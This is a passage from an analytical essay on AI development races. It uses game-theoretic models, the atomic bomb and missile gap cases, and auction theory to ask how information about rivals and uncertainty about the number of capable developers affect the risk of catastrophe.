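| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, but they note the exception in the second row. Teams can be safer if they know about each other than if each knows only about itself, provided that enmity is low and capability matters little compared with cutting corners. With five teams, the danger is high regardless of what they know.

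In all three conditions, the teams know exactly how cutting safety affects the chance of disaster. The result therefore supports caution about revealing progress but doesn't justify hiding evidence of danger. Progress and danger can be hard to separate in practice, because a test showing that a model can break into a bank is evidence of both. A lab could still publish how a safeguard failed without revealing how capable the model was.

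### When a small lead does not decide the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k is a team's capability minus its safety, then

chance that team 1 wins = exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The parameter m is the race's *decisiveness*. A team that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. The earlier model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

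Two equally capable teams that know they are equal will each choose a safety level of 2/(m × e), up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, they choose full safety when m is 2, 0.5 when m is 4, and 0.1 when m is 20. Teams have less reason to cut corners when doing so only slightly improves their chance of winning.

The table returns to the two pairs of teams above and shows the chance of disaster when e is 1.

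| Capabilities | Each knows its own; higher score always wins | Both known; higher score always wins | Both known; m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 20% | 80% | 48% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 20% | 0% | 9% |

Luck makes the close race safer but the uneven race more dangerous, because the laggard now wins one time in eight and has chosen a safety of only 0.29. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the first effect is stronger until m reaches 6. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge below that point, because many teams discover that they are far apart and compete less hard, and more dangerous above it, though the difference doesn't keep growing. By Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, the chance of disaster is about 49.5% in both conditions when m is infinite.

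*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft, reaches the same main result and applies it to AI. If developers can reach transformative AI by scaling up known methods, a small lead may be decisive, and hiding performance could reduce the risk. If there are many possible routes and nobody knows which will work, a small lead is less decisive and openness is safer. Nobody has measured *m* for AI, so the model can't settle how open labs should be about their progress.

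Both versions also consider what happens when losers can cause harm, as a losing lab could if its model did damage during testing. Each team then bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. When enmity is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, teams may choose half as much safety if the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's as they would if only the winner's mattered.

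Secrecy has a drawback that these models of one-off races omit. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs, and Emery and colleagues note that where agreements are possible, each side can use information about the other to make its own restraint depend on the other's.

### The German bomb

In both models, the teams have no false beliefs. A false belief can do more damage than ignorance. In the uneven race above, if the leader thinks its rival's capability is 1.4 when it is really 0.4, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80% instead of zero.

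The American atomic bomb project began with a mistake of this kind. In June 1942, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German physicists knew what the Americans knew. They knew much of it, but they had judged a bomb too difficult to build during the war. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress toward a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied that he couldn't accept this as final while any doubt remained.

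Documents found in Strasbourg in November 1944 gave firm evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even on reactors. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the mission that searched for German research, on these documents. The Germans had misjudged the race too. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes ten German physicists interned in England who believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima.

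Joseph Rotblat started work on the bomb because he feared a German one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls reasoning that if the bomb was taking the Americans so long, his fear that the Germans would be first was groundless. But Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, quotes him as saying that the Germans might have found a shortcut, so he carried on. When he learned in late 1944 that they had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

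Better intelligence therefore changed Rotblat's decision, and Albert Einstein later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail. But the intelligence didn't stop the project, which had started from fear of a German bomb and no longer depended on it by the time Germany's failure was certain. Rotblat writes that the colleagues who stayed most often cited scientific curiosity, while others hoped to shorten the war with Japan or feared for their careers. Most, he writes, were content to let others decide how to use their work.

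Emery-Xu and colleagues see the atomic bomb as an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and taking greater risks. But the mistaken fear of a German bomb also peaked in 1942, so we can't separate its effect from that of decisiveness.

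American experts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. They thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb and were wrong by almost four years, according to Houghton. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, underestimating a rival can make disaster less likely. If a leader with a capability of 1.6 thinks its rival's is 0.4 when it is really 1.4, the leader chooses full safety. A rival that knows the truth can then win with a safety of just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster is about 20%, compared with 80% if both know the truth. But the leader loses the race, so it has good reason to keep looking for better intelligence.

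### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile, and soon afterwards it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". One American intelligence estimate projected that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. That year, a new estimate, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the number of launchers at only 10 to 25. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviets actually had four missiles and the Americans had 40.

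CIA (1975) describes the missile gap dispute as essentially an information gap, which agents, intercepted communications and photographs closed in late 1961. An earlier draft paper, CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), argues that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but didn't cause it, and that the impression Soviet successes made on analysts, politicians and the public was more to blame. The CIA had an interest in defending its estimates, but Compton's warning also shows that people can overrate a rival without any intelligence to mislead them.

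Emery-Xu and colleagues think Khrushchev expected the Americans to give up once they believed they were far behind. Because he never proved his claims, the Americans still thought they could catch up, and they built missiles quickly. This explanation fits events up to 1961 better than later ones. In the model, a leader that knows it is far ahead can compete less, yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, although it had known for years that it was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues could reply that their model is about inventing a dangerous technology, not stockpiling an existing one, but then the missile gap would also be weak evidence for the model.

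Emery-Xu and colleagues' other examples fit better. Sputnik was public proof that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States sped up, launching its own satellite within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. Most countries without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are and don't try to catch up. The researchers chose each case to illustrate one combination of secrecy and distance, so the cases show that the effects can occur but not how often.

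### How far apart are American and Chinese developers?

The 2026 estimates given earlier for downloadable models put the Chinese developer Z.ai roughly four to seven months behind American developers, depending on the ability tested and who tested it.

These figures measure how long ago an American model had the same ability, not how long a Chinese developer would need to go further without American models to learn from. They also leave out anything developers in either country haven't released.

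People who oppose slowing down often appeal to this rivalry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that the United States can't pause because China won't. That is a claim about China's intentions, and it is a good reason not to pause only if Chinese developers are also close enough to overtake. If the American lead is between four and seven months, a three-month pause would leave American developers ahead even if Chinese developers carried on at their current speed, but a ten-month pause would lose the lead. The disagreement between the estimates matters only for pauses of between four and seven months.

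There is little public evidence about rivals' intentions. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 shows that at least one Chinese developer is willing to hold something back, though delaying publication is much easier than pausing development. The risk from a pause also depends on how hostile the rivals are, as well as how far apart they are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. In those cases a short pause by the leader would be fairly safe, but a long one might not be, because the laggard could catch up.

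China's lag is also the wrong measure for an American lab deciding whether to pause alone, because its nearest rival is probably another American lab, which could overtake it much sooner. The lag is more relevant to whether all the American labs could pause together without being overtaken.

### Whose advice to take

A developer that understands the danger but knows little about its rivals can calculate how high q, the probability that a rival will go first, must be before acting makes sense. In the opening example, taking the step is worth −2 and losing the race is worth −3, so the threshold is two thirds. The developer only needs good reason to think q is above or below that threshold. The best people to ask are those who have tested the rival's models or have evidence of its plans. The developer's own research managers are a poorer choice, because they can use the threat from a rival to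 argue for more money. Compton's warning in 1942 similarly supported the faster programme he wanted.

A developer in the opposite position may follow its rivals closely but have little evidence about the danger. It should rely on evaluators and on labs that have tested similar systems, and demand a margin of safety. It shouldn't treat a rival's haste as evidence that the step is safe, since the rival may be the one that has overestimated the step's value. The size of L, the harm from losing the race, is also partly a technical question because it depends on how dangerous the rival's system would be.

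Advisers should give separate estimates of the step's value, which depends on its danger, and of the loss from waiting, which depends on the rival. Suppose an evaluator estimates the first with a standard error of 0.5 and the second with a standard error of 2, while an intelligence analyst's standard errors are the reverse. If each gives only an overall judgment of whether to go ahead, the average of the two has a standard error of 1.46. Combining the evaluator's estimate of the step's value with the analyst's estimate of the loss from waiting reduces it to 0.71, provided that their errors are independent.

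Even a good estimate of q can become wrong once the developer acts on it. If the developer speeds up because a rival seems close, the rival may notice and speed up too, making the original fear come true. The developer can instead offer to wait for as long as its rival does, but it needs enough intelligence on the rival to know whether it is waiting.

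## What if nobody knows how many actors can act?

Knowing N, the number of capable actors, makes no difference if every actor follows its own estimate. Uncertainty about N does harm when actors try to correct for the unilateralist's curse but assume that too few others can act. In frontier AI, N could be two or many thousands, depending on the step, and the reliability of newcomers can matter more than their number.

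### Correcting for the wrong number

Suppose a step has a true value of −1 and every actor has a sigma of 1. With six actors, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is 64.5%. If the number of actors is equally likely to be two or ten, the average is still six, but the chance falls to 55.7%, halfway between 29.2% for two actors and 82.2% for ten. Each additional actor adds less risk than the one before, because its mistake changes the outcome only if all the others have held back.

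Actors who raise their thresholds to allow for the curse have to decide how many other actors to allow for. With Bostrom and colleagues' prior, the best threshold for two actors is 0.54. If every actor uses that threshold, at least one takes the harmful step 12.0% of the time when there are two actors and 47.1% of the time when there are ten. The table also shows how often the actors would miss a step that is as beneficial as the other is harmful, worth +1.

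| Threshold | Harmful step taken, 2 actors | Harmful step taken, 10 actors | Good step missed, 2 actors | Good step missed, 10 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 (best for two) | 12.0% | 47.1% | 10.4% | 0.001% |
| About 1.12 (best if 2 and 10 are equally likely) | 3.4% | 15.8% | 30.0% | 0.2% |
| About 1.51 (best for ten) | 1.2% | 5.9% | 48.3% | 2.6% |

Guessing too low leads to harmful steps and guessing too high leads to missed opportunities, so an actor should guess high if the harm could be catastrophic. A rough guess is enough, because the best threshold for acting rises slowly with the number of actors. Mistaking ten actors for twelve, for example, would hardly matter.

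Even a rough count of the actors can be hard to get. Bostrom and colleagues write that until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Anyone who counted only those governments would have missed the staff of *The Progressive*, who worked out the mechanism themselves.

### What being capable reveals

An actor that finds itself capable has some evidence that others are too. Suppose that N of 20 similar organisations can take a step, that N is equally likely to be 2 or 10, and that chance decides which organisations they are. Each organisation has a 10% chance of being capable if N is 2 and 50% if N is 10. One that discovers it is capable should therefore raise its probability that N is 10 from 50% to 83%. An outsider who knows nothing about any particular organisation should stay at 50%.

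Joseph Rotblat reasoned much this way in 1939. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar uranium experiments and could release the same information.

The inference is weaker for a leading lab. If organisations become capable in a predictable order, the first will be capable whether N is 2 or 10, so its own success is no evidence for either number. The third can rule out an N of 2. How an actor became capable is also evidence about N. If it used published methods and chips that anyone can buy, others could probably do the same, but if it made an unexpected discovery, it may well be alone.

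### What inaction reveals

If nobody has taken a step, there may be few actors able to take it, or the step may look bad to those who can. Suppose the step is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and N, the number of capable actors, is again equally likely to be 2 or 10. If an outsider learns that every capable actor has considered the step and held back, the outsider's probability that the step is harmful should rise from 50% to 97%, and their probability that there are ten actors should fall from 50% to about 20%.

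A capable actor has to combine this with the evidence from its own capability. Suppose its own estimate favours the step, but all the other capable actors have considered it and declined. If the actor knows there is only one other, the two verdicts cancel out and the step is still equally likely to be good or harmful. If it knows there are nine others, the step is almost certainly harmful. If it doesn't know which, and takes its own capability as evidence about N, the probability of harm is 69%. If it overlooks that evidence, it will put the probability at 56% and be too willing to go ahead.

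These figures are based on the assumption that the other actors have made up their minds and that everyone would know if one of them had acted. Neither is certain in AI. A lab that became able to act last week may not have decided whether to do so, and a lab that uses a dangerous system only internally may have acted without anyone outside knowing.

### Games and auctions with an unknown number of players

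Game theorists have a standard way to handle such problems. Myerson (1998), in *Population uncertainty and Poisson games*, developed a general class of games in which the number of players is uncertain. In the simplest kind, that number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many events happen when there are many opportunities and each has a small chance. If the expected number of actors is λ and each wrongly goes ahead with probability p, the chance that at least one does so is

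P = 1 − exp(−λp)

With λ = 6 and the 15.9% error rate of the first example, P is 61.4%. The formula is simple because the number of actors that make the mistake also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean λp.

Poisson games also have a property that Myerson calls environmental equivalence. A player's beliefs about the number of *other* players are the same as an outside observer's beliefs about the total. If an outsider expects six capable actors, a capable actor expects six rivals, or seven actors including itself. A capable actor raises its estimate further when N is equally likely to be 2 or 10. The outsider still expects six actors, but the capable actor expects 7.7 rivals.

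Auction theorists and the oil industry had taken up the question earlier. In the mid-1980s, a major oil company asked a researcher who later co-wrote a paper on the subject for a model to predict how many firms would bid in offshore auctions. In *Auctions with a stochastic number of bidders*, McAfee and McMillan (1987) studied bidders who know the probability of facing each number of rivals but not the actual number. A common result in this research is that such a bidder should bid a weighted average of the bids it would make if it knew the number of rivals.

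*Information Aggregation in Auctions with an Unknown Number of Bidders* (Harstad, Pekeč and Tsetlin, 2005) gives an example in which a seller offers many identical objects and each bidder's estimate of their value can be wrong by up to 0.5. If bidders know there are four bidders per object, they bid 0.25 below their estimates. If they know there are eight, they bid 0.375 below. If the two cases are equally likely, they bid 0.333 below, which gives the larger auction two thirds of the weight. The larger auction has twice as many bidders, so any one bidder is twice as likely to be in it. A capable actor should make the same inference about N.

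Adding bidders doesn't solve the problem. In a very large auction of this kind, the price ends up either 0.083 below the true value or 0.042 above it, although the bidders' combined estimates would reveal that value almost exactly. The seller can correct this by promising to sell twice as many objects if twice as many bidders appear. Bidders then know what share of them will win, so they don't need to know how many there are.

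A similar rule could help AI developers. If a step needs the approval of a fixed share of capable actors, such as a majority, each can vote on its own estimate without adjusting for N. Somebody would still have to find all the voters, and an undetected actor could ignore the vote.

Winning isn't always bad news when bidders don't know how many rivals they have. *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors* (Lauermann and Speit, 2023) describes a "winner's blessing" at low bids. A bidder who wins with a low bid probably had few rivals, and so has less reason to fear that many others judged the object less valuable. A developer that finds an opportunity untouched might likewise be one of very few able to take it. It needs some evidence that others were unable to act, rather than unconvinced, before it relies on that explanation.

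Some actors also know more about N than others. *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants* points out that members of a bidding ring know at least that the other members exist. Labs that share information through an industry body have the same advantage. A developer outside that body may underestimate N and set its threshold too low.

### Do people adjust to uncertain numbers?

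In the *volunteer's dilemma*, everyone in a group benefits if at least one member makes a sacrifice. One actor is enough, as in the unilateralist's curse. *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty* (Hillenbrand and Winter, 2017) reports an experiment that gave every member of a group €10 if anyone volunteered and charged each volunteer €4 or €5. Some participants knew that their group had three members. Others knew only that it was equally likely to have two, three or four members, or equally likely to have one, three or five.

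In theory, people should volunteer at the rate where the cost equals €10 times the chance that nobody else will. At a cost of €4, that rate is slightly more than a third in a group of three, and almost three fifths when the group could have one, three or five members, mainly because a participant might be alone. The experiment confirmed that uncertainty about group size made people more willing to volunteer. All the groups in a session were the same size, so being in a group gave participants no clue about how large it was. The result therefore shows how people respond to uncertainty about group size, but not whether they treat their own ability to act as evidence of how many others can.

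A lab that believes a risky step would benefit everyone might, like these volunteers, feel more obliged to act because it can't be sure anyone else will. But the volunteers gave something up to help the rest of their group, whereas releasing a model may be profitable for the lab and bad for everyone else.

Hillenbrand and Winter cite other experiments in which uncertainty about group size reduced contributions to a common fund, and some in which it had no effect. *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) reports a field experiment with more than 2,000 online workers. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, team size made no difference to volunteering. Workers volunteered more when they believed that others were volunteering too, even when this was very inefficient. If people don't adjust to group size in a simple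 task, labs may not raise their thresholds enough when they hear that N has grown.

### Who enters can matter more than how many

The table starts with five actors whose sigma is 1 and a harmful step with a true value of −2. Every actor takes its own estimate at face value.

| Actors | Chance that the harmful step goes ahead |
|---|---|
| The original five | 10.9% |
| Five more with a sigma of 0.5 | 10.9% |
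| Five more with a sigma of 1 | 20.6% |
| Five more with a sigma of 3, all making the same error | 33.4% |
| Five more with a sigma of 3, making independent errors | 79.2% |

One newcomer with a sigma of 3 adds about as much risk as 13 newcomers with a sigma of 1. A group that knows N exactly but nothing about how reliable the newcomers are could therefore misjudge the danger far more than one that has miscounted several well-informed actors. The evidence on late entrants leaves it uncertain whether newcomers to frontier AI are noisier.

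Noisy newcomers add much less risk if they all make the same error, because they then behave more like one actor than five.

The risk also depends on whether actors know how noisy their own judgments are. If all the actors start from the sceptical prior used earlier (mean −1, variance 1), the original five take the harmful step only 0.67% of the time. Adding five newcomers with a sigma of 3 raises this to 0.73% if the newcomers know their sigma, and to 58.1% if they believe it is 1.

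A useful estimate of N should therefore weight each actor by its chance of making the mistake. If there are two kinds of actor in the Poisson model, λp becomes λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂, the expected number of actors that would wrongly go ahead.

### How many frontier developers are there?

Governments often define frontier AI by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and puts additional duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue test makes sense for deciding who can afford to comply, but it can exclude small companies with very capable models, which still count towards N.

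Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed such thresholds. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 operations and two exceeded 10^26. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Models counted | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| All released by the end of the year, above 10^25 | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
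| All released by the end of the year, above 10^26 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, their 90% ranges contained every actual count, but they had used data from those years to build the model, which weakens the test. The forecasts also extrapolate from a database of notable models that misses some smaller ones, and they depend on assumptions about how quickly companies will buy computing power and how much of it they will use for training.

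These are counts of models, and one developer may release several. Kumar and Manning's assumptions about concentration give a rough limit on the number of developers. If the largest training run of a year takes half of all the computing power used to train released models, at most two developers can train on that scale, compared with 20 if it takes 5%. In past years the share had varied from 46% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 15% for the largest model of 2022. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to train at the largest scale, as newcomers such as xAI and Mistral had already begun to do.

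In the standard model, someone is much more likely to go ahead wrongly when there are 20 developers than when there are 2. If the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1 and the step's true value is −2, the chance that at least one developer goes ahead is 4.5% with 2 developers and 36.9% with 20.

Legal categories don't settle the number of capable actors either. Kumar and Manning point out that neither the EU nor the United States would regulate a model that a developer trained and offered only in China. That developer could still cause a catastrophe that reached Europe. But EU requirements may apply to companies that modify a model they could never have trained themselves.

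### The number depends on the step

If the dangerous step is training the most capable model, only developers near the frontier can take it. Kumar and Manning's forecast of about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest suggests that this group will stay fairly small. But if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, the number of models that reach it grows every year. Counting the models trained with more than 10^25 operations probably understates this growth, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power.

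Many more actors can use a trained model than could have trained it. If open-weight models stay only months behind the leading closed ones, a harmful use that only a few labs can attempt today could be available to thousands of people within a year. Publishing a model's weights is also a step that one developer can take alone.

Theft also increases N, but less visibly. A thief who copies a lab's weights can deploy the model without being able to train its successor, so N rises for deployment but not for training. The lab may not notice the theft for months, and until it does, it might take the lack of misuse as evidence that others consider deploying the model too dangerous, when the thief hasn't acted yet.

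Falling costs add actors more gradually. Suppose N starts at five and doubles every year, with sigma still 1 and the step still worth −2. The chance that somebody goes ahead rises from 10.9% to 60.2% in three years. To keep it at 10.9%, all 40 actors would have to raise their thresholds from 0 to about 0.76. That isn't a large change for any of them, but every actor would have to make it, including those that have only just become capable and have never heard of the curse.

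### More firms also change incentives

In the unilateralist's curse, a new actor adds another chance of error without changing how the others decide, but in a commercial race it may make all of them less careful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

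The model also has a critical number of firms. Firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are fewer than this, but when there are more, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well "participate and hope to be the one that wins." The logic is similar to that of Tan's model of two labs that each fear the other's system, but here the firms don't need to think they are safer than their rivals.

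This effect could add to the curse. In a simple calculation, at least one of ten actors with a sigma of 1 wrongly takes a step worth −2 in 20.6% of cases, compared with 10.9% for five actors. If competition among the ten also leads each to go ahead whenever its estimate is above −0.5, the figure rises to 49.9%. Sharing evidence would make their estimates more accurate, but competition would still give them a reason to take a step they expect to be slightly harmful.

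Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its rivals should slow down too. They also find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but makes it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. A regulator who doesn't know the number of firms at which this effect on safety reverses therefore can't be sure whether restricting computing power would reduce the risk. A new entrant can make the race safer if it is a public project that puts safety ahead of speed and leads private firms to be more careful.
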